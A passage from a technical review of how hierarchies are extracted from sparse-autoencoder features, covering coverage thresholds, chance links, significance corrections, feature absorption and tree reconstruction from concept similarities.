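Nobody appears to have run the exact test on SAE features, but Grandien and colleagues measured something close to it. They calculated how much siblings overlap, dividing the number of inputs on which both fire by the number on which at least one does. On a single tree, siblings would never fire together, so the result would be zero. For CLIP, the average was 0.32 for the SAE with nested sparsity, so its unusually deep hierarchy is far from being a tree of inputs. The averages were much lower for the TopK SAE (0.024) and the EWG-SAE (0.008).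 A low score is only weak evidence of a tree, however, because sparse features rarely overlap anyway. With 64 of 6,144 features active at a time, two unrelated features of average frequency would score about 0.005.

### Activation coverage as a one-sided test

For a proposed parent *p* and child *c*, let *n*₁₁ be the number of inputs on which both fire and *n*₀₁ the number on which only the child fires. Then

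coverage(*p*, *c*) = *n*₁₁ ÷ (*n*₁₁ + *n*₀₁)

Coverage is 1 when the child lies entirely inside the parent, which is the nested case of the exact test. A threshold of 0.9 allows for noise by letting up to a tenth of the child's inputs fall outside the parent.

The measure is one-sided because it leaves out *n*₁₀, the number of inputs on which only the parent fires. A coverage graph also doesn't show how many of its missing links are conflicts. In the table of captions, music covers jazz completely, jazz covers half of piano, and jazz covers none of cooking. The graph would link music to jazz but not jazz to piano or cooking, even though jazz and cooking fit on one tree while jazz and piano do not.

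Leaving out *n*₁₀ has another consequence: a parent that fires on almost everything will cover almost any child.

### Links that arise by chance

Suppose a parent fires on half of all inputs and an unrelated child fires on 20, the minimum that Grandien and colleagues accept. Each of those 20 inputs has an even chance of activating the parent too, and coverage reaches 0.9 if at least 18 of them do. There are 190 ways to choose 18 inputs out of 20, 20 ways to choose 19, and one way to choose all 20. The probability is therefore

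(190 + 20 + 1) ÷ 2²⁰ = 211 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0002

This probability is small for one pair, but 500,000 such pairs would produce about 100 false links. Twenty half-active features in a dictionary of 25,000 would form that many pairs if the other features were all as rare as this child.

The probability depends heavily on how common the parent is:

| Parent active on | Child on 20 inputs, threshold 0.9 | Child on 20 inputs, threshold 0.75 | Child on 100 inputs, threshold 0.9 |
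|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of inputs | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁵¹ |
| 50% | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 80% | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.006 |
| 95% | 0.92 | over 0.99 | 0.99 |

As the data grow, the coverage of an unrelated child approaches the parent's base rate, the share of all inputs on which the parent fires. More data will eventually remove the false link if the base rate is below the threshold, but will make the link practically certain if the base rate is above it.

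Chance links are mainly a risk for rare children under dense parents, and most SAE features fire too rarely to be such parents. When 64 of 6,144 features are active on each input, the average feature fires on about 1% of inputs, and the chance that it covers 18 of an unrelated child's 20 inputs is about 2 × 10⁻³⁴. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.75, the value used by Wittenmayer and colleagues, makes a chance link about a hundred times more likely when the parent fires on half of all inputs. But their average feature fired on roughly three million patches, so chance links from sampling are unlikely.

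The risk can be larger than the table suggests if coverage is weighted so that strong activations of the child count for more. If five of the 20 inputs account for 90% of the child's total activation, a half-active parent only needs to fire on those five, which has a probability of at least 1 in 32.

Inputs are also often not independent. Patches from one picture resemble one another, as do words from one document. If a child's 20 patches come from just two pictures, and the parent tends to be active across a whole picture or not at all, there are only two independent trials. A parent active on half of all inputs would then cover all 20 patches by chance a quarter of the time.

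### Correcting for chance

The simplest correction is to compare coverage with the parent's base rate. Data miners have the same problem with shopping baskets, where they call the share of butter buyers who also buy bread the "confidence" of a rule leading from butter to bread. Hämäläinen (2014), in *Assessing the statistical significance of association rules*, shows that minimum levels of confidence and frequency can let spurious rules through and also exclude significant ones, because significance depends on how common the bread is. A common remedy, which *New probabilistic interest measures for association rules* (2008) examines, is a ratio called lift:

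lift = coverage ÷ base rate of the parent

A coverage of 0.95 gives a lift of 95 if the parent fires on 1% of inputs, but a lift of only 1 if it fires on 95%. However, lift can be high for rare features that barely overlap. If two features each fire on 20 of 500,000 inputs and have one input in common, their lift is 1,250, even though coverage is only 0.05. Lift is therefore better as an additional condition than as a replacement for coverage.

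A significance test accounts for the parent's base rate and the number of inputs behind the link. The calculation that gave 211/2²⁰ is such a test, and it works for any base rate. But it can't establish which feature is the parent, since, as Hämäläinen points out, the direction of a rule is statistically a matter of choice. Comparing *n*₁₀ with *n*₀₁ gives evidence of direction, because a real parent should often fire without the child, while the child should rarely fire without the parent.

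Shuffling is useful when the probabilities are hard to calculate. For each feature, the researcher randomly reassigns its activations to different inputs, which preserves how often and how strongly it fires but breaks its relation to other features. The researcher then rebuilds the graph with the same threshold and pruning rules. If the real graph has 3,000 links and the shuffled graphs average 150, perhaps 5% of the real links arose by chance.

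When the inputs are patches or words, the shuffle should move whole pictures or documents so that neighbouring inputs stay together. A plain shuffle also changes how many features are active on each input, which a TopK SAE holds fixed. A stricter version would swap activations while preserving the totals for each input and each feature. Grandien and colleagues gave random reference values for four of their seven measures, but not for coverage.

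Testing many pairs requires a separate correction. *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining* (2011) notes that if 1,000 random rules are tested at a significance level of 0.05, about 50 will look significant. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 6,144 features, there are about 37.7 million ordered pairs, so each link would need a probability below 1.3 × 10⁻⁹. Under a parent that is active on half of all inputs, a child with 20 inputs could never meet this threshold, since even complete coverage has a probability of about 10⁻⁶. The child would need at least 30 inputs with complete coverage, or about 50 with coverage of 0.9.

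Such a strict rule will reject some true links. Hämäläinen describes an alternative by Geoffrey Webb, in which researchers find candidate rules in one part of the data and test them in another. Only the candidates then count toward the number of tests. The TopK graph that Grandien and colleagues built for CLIP had about 3,000 links, so the required probability would rise to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. They already build and score their graphs on separate images, so they could test each link this way with little extra work.

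### False parents that are not accidents

These corrections address chance co-occurrence, but features can also fire together reliably without one being a more general version of the other. Grandien and colleagues give an example from CLIP in which a parent feature, automatically labelled "asheville", responds mainly to birds flying against an open sky, while its children include features for the moon and for plants. They attribute the grouping to spurious co-occurrence.

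Cao and colleagues studied two such failures in detail, using SAEs with 24,576 features trained on the small language model GPT-2. In the first, a dense feature fired on 20% of test tokens (words or pieces of words). Its vector pointed close to the main direction in which the model's activations vary. The feature had no recognisable meaning at the level of single tokens, but it completely covered most of the rarer, interpretable features that coverage identified as its children.

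Corrections for chance would not remove these links. A parent that fires on 20% of all tokens and on every token where the child fires gives a lift of 5. Even if the child fires on only 20 tokens, the probability of this overlap under independence is 0.2²⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴, well below the Bonferroni threshold. The association is statistically real, but part of it may come from the Tree SAE's gate.

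The second failure involved a feature in another Tree SAE that fired mainly on expressions of time such as "today", "morning" and the names of weekdays. Coverage identified three children for it. Two were specialised time features, including one for Monday, but the third fired on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature was also weakly active on those words. Coverage counts any activation above zero, so these weak activations counted as much as strong ones.

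Weighting coverage by activation strength doesn't necessarily solve this. Wittenmayer and colleagues weight by the child's strength, while the parent only has to count as active. They do require a feature to exceed an estimated threshold to count, which should exclude some faint responses. Cao and colleagues compared four variants of masked cosine similarity on their own test of hierarchical pairs. The variant that reduced activations to on and off did best, and the one that combined activation strengths with scaling by the maximum activation did worst.

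The failures also occur in SAEs without a gate. In a Matryoshka SAE, Cao and colleagues found a parent with two children at coverage of about 0.98 or higher, one of which was unrelated to it. But high coverage often did reflect a related meaning. In a TopK SAE, all five children they examined for one parent had coverage above 0.98 and were related to it. These cases were hand-picked, so they show that false parents exist but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

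### The reconstruction condition

Cao and colleagues' remedy is to require a parent to resemble its child's concept in addition to covering it. They define a reconstruction score

*S*(*p*, *c*) = min(*d*\* · *d*_c, *d*\* · *d*_p)

Here *d*_p and *d*_c are the vectors that the parent and child features contribute to the SAE's reconstruction, and *d*\* is the true direction of the child's concept in the model's activations. All have length 1, so each dot product is a cosine similarity. The score is the smaller of the two similarities, so it is high only if both features point towards the concept. For example, if the similarities are 0.6 for the child and 0.4 for the parent, the score is 0.4. If an unrelated parent has a similarity of 0.02, the score is at most 0.02, however well the child fits.

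The true direction is unknown, so Cao and colleagues estimate it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to separate the tokens on which the child fires from all other tokens. The probe's weights serve as *d*\*. On this measure, the political feature scored much lower with its supposed parent than the two time features did. The dense feature had low similarity to the probes for all ten children with the highest coverage.

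It may seem simpler to compare the parent's vector directly with the child's. But those two vectors are nearly perpendicular even in pairs with complete coverage, with an average absolute similarity of 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in a TopK SAE. Training encourages this, because a child that repeated its parent's direction would add little to the reconstruction. The child's encoder vector, which determines when the child fires, doesn't work either. Cao and colleagues show that after training it is approximately

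*e*_c ≈ *d*_c − *k* *d*_p, where *k* = *d*_p · *d*_c

Its product with *d*_p is therefore *k* − *k* = 0, whether the parent is right or wrong. The score is also limited because *d*_p and *d*_c are nearly perpendicular. If they were exactly perpendicular, the squares of their similarities to *d*\* would add up to at most 1, so the score could not exceed 1/√2, or about 0.71.

The similarity condition can't replace coverage. The Monday feature's probe was more similar to a feature for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" than to the time feature, so choosing a parent by similarity alone would have put Monday under the prefixes. The time feature is the better parent by coverage, because it is general enough to include the Monday feature's uses.

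To measure how often links fail, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parents from the more active half of each SAE's features and trained a probe for each of their proposed children. A pair passed if both the parent and the child were among the five features most similar to the probe, and the error rate was the share of pairs that failed. They compared Tree SAEs with TopK, Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs at several levels of sparsity, and plotted the error rates without listing them. Substantially more pairs passed in Tree SAEs. Within Tree SAEs, links from the tree did slightly better than links found by masked cosine similarity, but some of the tree's links still failed.

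The comparison somewhat favours the Tree SAE, because its training loss is meant to produce the alignment that the test measures. The supporting proof covers only one parent with one child. It allows two outcomes: either the reconstruction score is high, or the parent learns the child's concept outright and the child contributes nothing. In this setting, the loss is lowest in the second outcome, where the score is zero. A parent with several different children can't specialise in all of them, which probably makes the second outcome less common in practice, but the proof doesn't cover that situation.

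A correct link can still fail the test. Five near-copies of the child would fill the top five places and push out a correct parent. A very general parent is also more likely to fail, because it fires on many of the tokens that the probe learns to reject. As a parent of "owl", "animal" may therefore fail more often than "bird", even if both are correct. A pair can also fail because the child is a poor match for its own probe.

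Cao and colleagues found that in TopK SAEs, children with higher coverage generally did better on the reconstruction test. This is some evidence that the two conditions identify the same kind of relation, but they are not independent, because both depend on when the child feature fires. The probe is trained on the tokens where the child feature fires as the correct examples of the concept, so if the Monday feature misses some Mondays or fires on unrelated words, the probe will reproduce those errors. Using the probe also assumes that a single direction can represent the concept. Training it on human-labelled text would remove the dependence on the child feature, but only for concepts that people have labelled.

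## What missed activations do to the tree

A single missed activation can turn a nested pair of features into a conflicting pair. The effect of such misses on an extracted hierarchy depends on how researchers fit the tree and on whether the misses are random or concentrated on one child feature.

### The tree with the fewest corrections

Biologists with a noisy table of traits often look for the tree that fits after the fewest changes to the table. For each candidate tree, the method assigns every trait to the branch that suits it best and counts the entries that would have to change to make the fit perfect. Filling in a missing 1 can have a different weight from deleting a false one:

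cost of a tree = sum over traits of the smallest value, over all branches, of (*w*_fill × 0s changed to 1 + *w*_delete × 1s changed to 0)

The method selects the tree whose corrections have the lowest total weight. Nobody appears to have fitted SAE features this way, but it is the obvious next step after finding conflicts. The jazz and piano features from the earlier captions conflict because the jazz pianist activates both. Any one of four corrections would remove the conflict. Adding jazz to the Schubert sonata puts piano below jazz, adding piano to the trumpet solo puts jazz below piano, and deleting either feature from the jazz pianist makes them siblings. With equal weights, the four corrections tie, and all of them treat a real overlap between two concepts as a measurement error.

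Satas, Myers and Shah (2026) prove in *Statistical Inconsistency of Error-correction Objectives for Perfect Phylogenies* that adding traits does not guarantee that the true tree will need the fewest corrections. For any positive weights, and any rates of missed and false 1s above zero and below one half, there is a true tree and a way of distributing traits over its branches for which the method fails to converge on that tree, however many traits it has. It can even converge on one particular wrong tree, so that more data makes that tree look better supported. Long-branch attraction requires traits that change more than once, but here every trait arises once and never disappears, so measurement errors alone cause the failure.

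The proof needs only three leaves. Suppose A and B belong together, C is separate, and most traits belong to C alone. A false 1 on B makes such a trait look like evidence for grouping B with C. The trait looks like evidence for the true group, A with B, only if A and B both get false 1s and C gets a miss, which is always less likely. If enough traits belong to C alone, the wrong tree needs fewer corrections than the true one.

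### A false level in a four-input hierarchy

The mechanism does not require false firings. Satas and colleagues illustrate it with four leaves and only missed 1s, and their example translates directly into concepts. Suppose the inputs are an owl, a robin, a salmon and a trout. The true tree is balanced, with birds on one side and fish on the other. The rival tree is a chain that groups the owl with the robin, then adds the salmon, then the trout. It has no group for "fish", and it includes one that matches no concept, "animals other than trout".

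An "animal" feature should fire on all four inputs. Suppose it misses each one independently with probability 0.1 and never fires falsely. With equal weights, the corrections are:

| "Animal" fires on | Probability | Corrections, balanced tree | Corrections, chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four | 0.6561 | 0 | 0 |
| all but the trout | 0.0729 | 1 | 0 |
| all but one of the others | 0.2187 | 1 | 1 |
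| salmon and trout | 0.0081 | 0 | 1 |
| owl and robin | 0.0081 | 0 | 0 |
| any other pair | 0.0324 | 1 | 1 |
| one input or none | 0.0037 | 0 | 0 |

The trees differ in two rows. A feature that misses only the trout needs no correction on the chain, where it fits the group "animals other than trout". A feature that misses both birds needs no correction on the balanced tree, where it fits the fish. One miss is more likely than two, so the chain needs 0.0729 − 0.0081 = 0.0648 fewer corrections per animal feature on average. The balanced tree needs 0.324 corrections and the chain 0.2592. Both averages are below the feature's average of 0.4 errors because some errors are mistaken for real structure, more of them on the chain.

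However, one fish feature outweighs many animal features. It fires on both fish with probability 0.81, and the chain then needs a correction that the balanced tree doesn't. The chain wins only if animal features outnumber fish features by more than 0.81 ÷ 0.0648, or 12.5 to 1. For a general miss rate *α*, the ratio is 1 ÷ (*α*(1 − 2*α*)), which is never below 8 to 1 and rises to about 100 to 1 when *α* is 0.01. An SAE would need many near-duplicate general features to reach this ratio, so in a small hierarchy with one feature per concept, the true tree should usually survive this error.

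Flat hierarchies are less well protected against missed activations. Satas and colleagues consider only binary trees, but many parents in SAE hierarchies have a dozen or more children. If the four animals really formed one flat group, adding a level could never increase the number of corrections, because each trait goes on whichever branch needs the fewest. Here the chain would reduce that number from 0.3402 to 0.2592 per animal feature. Without a penalty for extra levels, a minimum-correction method would add false ones to any flat group.

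Better weights don't solve the problem. Satas and colleagues show that the same method, with particular weights, chooses the tree and branch assignments that together make the data most probable. For a miss rate *α* and a false-firing rate *β*, the weights are log((1 − *β*)/*α*) for filling in a miss and log((1 − *α*)/*β*) for deleting a false 1. With no false firings, deletion becomes impossible, and the chain's advantage per animal feature grows to 0.0729. Each fish feature also counts more against the chain, so it would need about 22 animal features for each fish feature. Satas and colleagues speculate that summing over all possible assignments, instead of using only the best one, might avoid the bias.

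### How often the wrong tree wins

Satas and colleagues tested whether this matters outside constructed cases by simulating 500 random trees for each size from five to nine leaves. They used error rates typical of single-cell DNA sequencing, with 20% of true 1s missed and 1% of 0s turned into false 1s. For each tree, they drew 1,000 sets of branch lengths under each of four models, where a branch's length is the share of traits that arise on it. They calculated whether any tree one rearrangement away from the true one had a lower expected cost.

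| How traits are distributed over branches | Wrong tree wins, 5 leaves | Wrong tree wins, 9 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly evenly | about 0.1% | about 0.1% |
| At random | 13.3% | 25.7% |
| More on the trunk, shared by all leaves | 34.8% | 46.8% |
| More on branches above large groups | 11.8% | 51.3% |

These percentages are based on expected costs, so collecting more traits would not lower them. They may be too low, because a more distant tree could beat the true tree even where no neighbouring tree does. With nine leaves and most traits above large groups, a chain built to resemble the true tree beat it about half of the time when it was two rearrangements away, and about 15% of the time when it was three away.

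The two highest rates come from settings where general traits are common. SAE dictionaries probably have far more specific features than general ones, so the rate for a concept hierarchy could be much lower. But it could be higher for hierarchies with hundreds of leaves, because the rate rose with size in every model except the even one. Nobody has run the simulation with proportions taken from an SAE.

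At these error rates, the winning trees tended to be deeper and more lopsided than the true ones. For a concept hierarchy, that would mean long chains of intermediate concepts where the model has a few broad branches. When false 1s are common, though, the method favours balanced trees. Both kinds of error occur in SAE features, so predicting the direction of the bias would require measuring both rates.

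### More inputs instead of more features

The theorem applies when the number of traits grows and the set of leaves stays fixed. Interpretability researchers usually do the reverse, running an SAE with a fixed dictionary on more inputs. Each new input is a new leaf, so the theorem doesn't cover what happens as the number of inputs grows. Training more SAEs on the same model would add features, but their errors would probably not be independent, since the SAEs would all be trained on the same activations.

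What happens to activation coverage as inputs accumulate is simpler to work out. If a parent misses a fixed share of its inputs at random, its coverage of every true child converges to one minus that share. The child's own misses make no difference, because coverage counts only inputs on which the child fires. A true link therefore survives in the long run if the parent's miss rate is below one minus the threshold, and disappears if it is above. With the threshold of 0.9 that Grandien and colleagues used, the probability that a true link survives is:

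| Parent's miss rate | Child active on 20 inputs | Child active on 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.92 | over 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 15% | 0.40 | under 0.00001 |

The 10% in the animal example is exactly at the threshold, so the chance that the tree includes the link stays close to 50% however many inputs there are.

Random misses can therefore cause minimum-correction fitting to add a false level and a coverage threshold to remove a real one. Suppose bird misses 15% of its inputs and animal misses 5%. With enough data, bird loses owl, robin and all its other children at once. Animal still covers all of them, as well as bird, so the graph loses the middle level and shows bird, owl and robin as siblings directly below animal.

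### Feature absorption

Misses in SAEs are often systematic. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to fire where a more specific feature fires instead. David Chanin and colleagues, who named the phenomenon in 2024, found features for words starting with "s" that did not fire on particular "s" words.

Sparse training encourages this. Suppose 5% of inputs show birds, a fifth of which are owls, and the model represents an owl as the sum of a bird direction and an owl direction. A faithful SAE activates two features on each owl and one on each other bird, for an average of 0.06 per input. But the owl feature could instead learn the sum of both directions, and the bird feature could stop firing on owls. This would reconstruct the inputs equally well with an average of only 0.05 active features. An SAE that penalises activity would then get a lower loss, and one with a fixed number of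 active features could use the freed slot on each owl picture for another feature.

The effect on the tree depends on which activations are missed. Suppose the bird feature should fire on 1,000 inputs, 100 of them owls, and misses 100. If the misses are random, its coverage of each kind of bird is about 0.9. If all the misses are owls, its coverage of owls is 0 and its coverage of every other kind is 1. The overall miss rate is 10% in both cases, but in the second, owl appears as a sibling of bird instead of its child, while the rest of the hierarchy looks correct.

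The exact test for nesting can't detect this, because bird and owl never fire together and so count as properly disjoint. Partial absorption does produce a conflict, but minimum-correction fitting may resolve it the wrong way. If bird fires on 30 of the 100 owls, deleting those 30 activations takes fewer corrections than adding the missing 70, so owl again becomes a sibling of bird if deletions and additions are weighted equally. A coverage threshold is even more sensitive to absorption. If bird also misses 2% of inputs at random, absorbing a little over 8% of the owls brings coverage below 0.9.

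One possible check is to compare the parent's misses across children. With a random miss rate of 10%, bird should miss about 10 of 100 owls, give or take 3, so 35 misses would be strong evidence that owls are a special case. The candidate children can't come from the coverage graph, which has already excluded the absorbed ones, but the features' vectors may help find them. In the model above, the owl vector after full absorption has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the bird vector, if the two original directions are perpendicular and equally long. Two features with similar vectors that rarely fire together would therefore be good candidates.

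"Absorption" has a second meaning that leads to a different error. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use it for cases where specific concepts collapse into a general one, so that a dictionary represents apple, banana and pear only through a shared fruit direction. Suppose *k* of these concepts are present, each differs from the shared direction by a component of length *r*, and every active feature costs *λ*. Separate features reconstruct the input perfectly at a cost of *λk*. The fruit feature alone costs *λ* plus an error of *r*²*k*, which is cheaper when

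*λ* > *r*²*k* ÷ (*k* − 1)

For *r* = 0.5, this threshold is 0.5 with two fruits present and 0.33 with four. In this case, the hierarchy keeps the parent but loses its children.

### Absorption in a language model

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of parent activations in 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. They used the spelling of about 169,000 tokens because it provides concepts that are certain to be nested. For example, every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s". They counted a token as absorbed if a linear probe could read its first letter from the model's activations, but the letter's main features did not fire and another feature supplied much of the letter's direction instead.

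In TopK SAEs with about 65,000 features, of which 20 to 40 were active per token, absorption affected 22% to 32% of the tokens whose letter the probe could identify. No TopK SAE with 160 or more active features exceeded 2.4%. SAEs that penalise activity instead of fixing the number of active features stayed below 8%, but the sparsest of them had no proper feature for the letter that could be absorbed.

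The next table covers the letter features in the 65,000-feature TopK SAEs. Here, any other feature counts as a child if at least half of its tokens start with the letter.

| Active features per token | Parent fires when a child fires | Only a child fires, share of the letter's tokens | Parent's tokens that start with the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 80% |
| 160 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 42% |
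| 640 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 16% |

With 40 active features, typical links would fail any reasonable coverage threshold, and with 160 they would just pass a threshold of 0.9. The same model could therefore appear to have a flat set of features or a hierarchy, depending on a setting of the SAE. The last column shows that by 640, the supposed parent fires on at least half of the tokens for about nine different letters, so it covers its children largely because it is so broad. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent activations could be more useful than a sparser one without meaningful structure. These figures suggest a limit to how far sparsity can usefully be reduced.

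In TopK SAEs, a missing parent usually still responds to the input, but other features have higher values. When a child fired without its parent in SAEs with 20 active features, the parent's value before the TopK cut was positive on 85% to 96% of tokens, compared with 2% to 12% for a random feature. Computing coverage from the values before the cut might therefore recover lost links, although nobody seems to have tried this. Raising the number of active features slightly would not be enough, because in SAEs with 80 or more active features, the parent's median rank on tokens where it was missing was between 500 and 2,900.

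### When the lost child was never a child

The owl example assumes that the absorbing feature is a true child, but the measurements cast doubt on this. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found 7,067 absorbing features across 31 SAEs, and none had as much as 70% of its tokens inside its parent. Absorption could reduce this overlap even for a true child, but it can't explain why about half of these features' tokens didn't start with the letter.

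In one SAE, the feature for "s" missed 682 tokens that start with that letter. Absorption accounted for 486 of them, and a single other feature absorbed 306. That feature fires on "st" anywhere in a token, including "estanding" and "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens start with "s". The two concepts overlap, but neither contains the other. A coverage graph without a link between them is therefore correct, and adding the link as a repair would create spurious nesting.

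Spelling may be a poor guide to concepts such as bird and owl, because letters can occur anywhere in a word. But categories didn't nest well in a smaller test with word lists either. Zhang, Lin and colleagues matched each list, such as weekdays, and each broader group, such as time, to the smallest feature that covered at least 70% of it. In 60% of cases, neither feature contained the other, compared with 13% when random words from the group replaced the list. Only 12% were properly nested. The weekdays had their own feature, but it lay outside the one for time. This could reflect absorption or a real difference between the model's categories and human ones, and we can't tell which from the counts alone.

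Misses can also be concentrated without absorption. The letter features often missed Indonesian verbs, even ones whose first letter the probe could read, and other features rarely represented the letter instead. Of 84 missed verbs starting with "ber", only one met the criterion for absorption. These misses probably occurred because the model encodes the first letter of these words weakly. Absorption explained just 19% of all tokens missed by the features matched to letters. Across SAEs, the plain miss rate had a correlation of only 0.15 with absorption. The correlation rose to 0.95 when the researchers counted only misses on which another feature associated with the letter fired. When a coverage score is low, researchers should therefore check which features are active on the missed inputs.

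### Soft absorption

The graded weakening of parents that Grandien and colleagues observed is a soft form of absorption, in which the parent loses strength without switching off. The owl model allows for it, because the owl feature can take over any fraction *δ* of the bird direction. If the true strengths of bird and owl on a picture are *b* and *o*, the features fire with strengths

bird feature = *b* − *δo*, owl feature = *o*

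and the reconstruction remains perfect as long as *b* is at least *δo*. Suppose two owl pictures have a true bird strength of 1 and owl strengths of 0.4 and 0.8. Without absorption, the bird feature fires at 1 on both. With *δ* = 1, it fires at 0.6 and 0.2.

Plain coverage is 1 in either case because the bird feature is active on both pictures, but tests that use activation strength give different results. The parent is now weaker than the child on the second picture, so it fails the dominance test there. The cosine similarity between the two features' activations falls from 0.95 to 0.71. If a researcher counts a feature as active only above 0.3, coverage drops to one half. A TopK SAE can have the same effect by setting the weakened parent's activation to zero. Soft absorption can therefore become hard absorption without further change to the features' directions.

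Correlation between the strengths of parent and child is the most direct test for the soft form, but it needs a realistic baseline. If *b* and *o* vary equally and have a true correlation of *ρ*, the features' correlation is

(*ρ* − *δ*) ÷ √(1 + *δ*² − 2*ρδ*)

With *δ* = 0.5, a true correlation of 0.3 becomes −0.21. A correlation near zero is harder to interpret, because it could mean moderate absorption or that the two strengths are unrelated. The strengths are unrelated by default in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which generates artificial data for evaluating SAEs. Its child features keep their own strength whenever the parent is active, unless they are set to scale with the parent. An SAE that recovered the default data perfectly would show little correlation between parent and child.

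Grandien and colleagues found average correlations above zero for every type of SAE that produced a hierarchy. The many parents with negative correlations are better evidence of soft absorption than a low average would be, but some of them may be cases of hard absorption. The score covers every input on which a child fires, and it counts a parent that doesn't fire as having zero strength. If a parent fails to fire on the 10% of inputs where its children are strongest, the correlation can turn negative even if the parent's strength is unaffected everywhere else. Computing the score only on inputs where the parent is active would help separate the two forms.

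Soft absorption also makes it risky to remove false links by requiring the parent to fire strongly. This rule would remove the political feature that Cao and colleagues found under a time feature, but it could also remove a true child that has absorbed part of its parent. Their reconstruction condition should be better at distinguishing these cases because, even after soft absorption, the parent's vector points partly towards a true child's concept but not towards an unrelated feature's concept.

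## Building a tree from similarities between concepts

A feature that fails to fire can break a correct link, so it helps to have evidence that doesn't depend on firing, such as the similarity between two concepts' vectors. From here on, the leaves of the tree are the concepts, and the data are one similarity for each pair.

### Tree distances

Tree distances add up the branch lengths on the path between two leaves. Suppose a tree joins robin with penguin at one junction and salmon with seahorse at another. Robin and salmon are typical of their groups and sit on outer branches of length 1. Penguin and seahorse are less typical and sit on outer branches of length 5. The inner branch between the two junctions has length 1. The three possible pairings give these sums:

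| Pairing | Distances | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| robin–penguin, salmon–seahorse | 6 + 6 | 12 |
| robin–salmon, penguin–seahorse | 3 + 11 | 14 |
| robin–seahorse, penguin–salmon | 7 + 7 | 14 |

Each sum includes all four outer branches once, which gives 12. The sums for the two wrong pairings also include the inner branch twice, which brings them to 14. The smallest sum therefore identifies the correct pairing, and half the difference between it and the other two, (14 − 12) ÷ 2 = 1, is the length of the inner branch. Average-linkage clustering would start by wrongly joining robin and salmon, because they are the two closest leaves.

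The four-point condition requires the two largest of the three sums to be equal. *A few logs suffice to build (almost) all trees (II)* cites Peter Buneman's proof that a table of distances fits a tree exactly when every set of four leaves meets this condition, and that the tree is then unique. If all three sums are equal, the inner branch has length zero and the four leaves form a star. A hundred concepts contain about 3.9 million sets of four, which a computer can check quickly.

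### Why similarities need a logarithm

Turning similarities into tree distances requires a model of how similarity declines along a path. In a latent tree model, each leaf and junction has a random variable, and we observe only the variables at the leaves. Each variable is independent of the rest of the tree once we know the values of its neighbours. For a concept, the variable could be a feature's activation on a random input. If we have only one vector per concept, each coordinate can serve as a sample. The correlation between two concepts is then the cosine similarity of their vectors after subtracting each vector's mean from its coordinates.

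Take two leaves *x* and *y* on either side of a junction *h*, with all three variables scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the expected value of *x* for a given *h* is proportional to *h*. The constant of proportionality must then be the correlation *r*(*x*, *h*), and the same goes for *y*. Since *x* and *y* are independent once *h* is known,

*r*(*x*, *y*) = average of *r*(*x*, *h*)*h* × *r*(*h*, *y*)*h* = *r*(*x*, *h*) × *r*(*h*, *y*)

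Repeating this step along a longer path shows that the correlation between two leaves is the product of the correlations on the branches between them. Logarithms turn products into sums, so −ln|*r*| is a tree distance. We take the absolute value because a branch can reverse the sign of a correlation without weakening it.

The proportionality holds for jointly Gaussian variables. It also holds when all the variables, including the hidden ones at the junctions, are binary, because a straight line can always pass through two points. The two states don't have to be equally common, which removes one of the earlier worries about SAE features. Activation strengths, which are zero on most inputs and vary widely on the rest, fit neither case, so for them the product rule is at best an approximation.

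Without the logarithm, the four animals would be paired incorrectly. If each unit of branch length has a flip probability of 0.1, its correlation is 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, and the correlation over a distance *d* is 0.8*ᵈ*. Robin and penguin have a correlation of 0.262, as do salmon and seahorse, for a total of 0.524. Robin and salmon have 0.512, and penguin and seahorse 0.086, for a total of 0.598. The second total is higher, so adding the similarities directly would give the wrong pairing. With logarithms, the three sums are 2.68, 3.12 and 3.12. The correct pairing has the smallest sum, and half the gap between it and the other two is 0.22, or −ln 0.8.

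*Spectral neighbor joining for reconstruction of latent tree models* (Jaffe, Amsel and colleagues, 2020) uses a similarity based on determinants of conditional probability tables for variables with more than two states. This similarity also multiplies along paths, and with two states it equals the absolute correlation.

### Word co-occurrence and the shape of a taxonomy

The best evidence that similarities in a language model follow a taxonomy comes from Nava and Wyart. They start from text, using a measure of how often two words occur near each other compared with chance:

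*M*(*i*, *j*) = 2(*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) ÷ (*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

Here *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words together, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are their separate probabilities. The measure is zero for words that co-occur as often as expected by chance, and it can't go above 2 or below −2. Earlier work showed that word2vec vectors are approximately the leading directions of this table.

The theory assumes that, apart from random fluctuations, *M* depends only on the number of steps between two words in WordNet, and that it is positive and falls with every step. Nava and Wyart checked this on average using English Wikipedia, counting word pairs up to 16 positions apart in the text and giving closer pairs more weight. They sampled 5,000 pairs at each WordNet distance from zero to six steps, and the average *M* fell roughly exponentially. It also fell with distance among pairs whose lowest shared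 ancestor was at the same depth, so the decline isn't just a side effect of how specific that ancestor is.

The theorem then describes the table for a symmetrical tree, such as one with organism at the top, plant and animal below it, and flower, tree, bird and fish at the bottom. Swapping the two branches below any junction leaves all distances unchanged. Because of this symmetry, each main direction of variation can be one of two kinds: it either depends only on a word's depth or contrasts the two sides of a single junction. A contrast at a higher junction accounts for at least as much variation as one lower down, because the calculation for a taller subtree contains the calculation for a shorter one. Broad distinctions therefore come first. With the exponential decline that Nava and Wyart fitted, the seven words give these values:

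| Direction | Variation (eigenvalue) |
|---|---|
| Depth only, with the same sign for every word | 3.47 |
| Plants against animals | 2.71 |
| Flower against tree, and bird against fish | 1.80 each |
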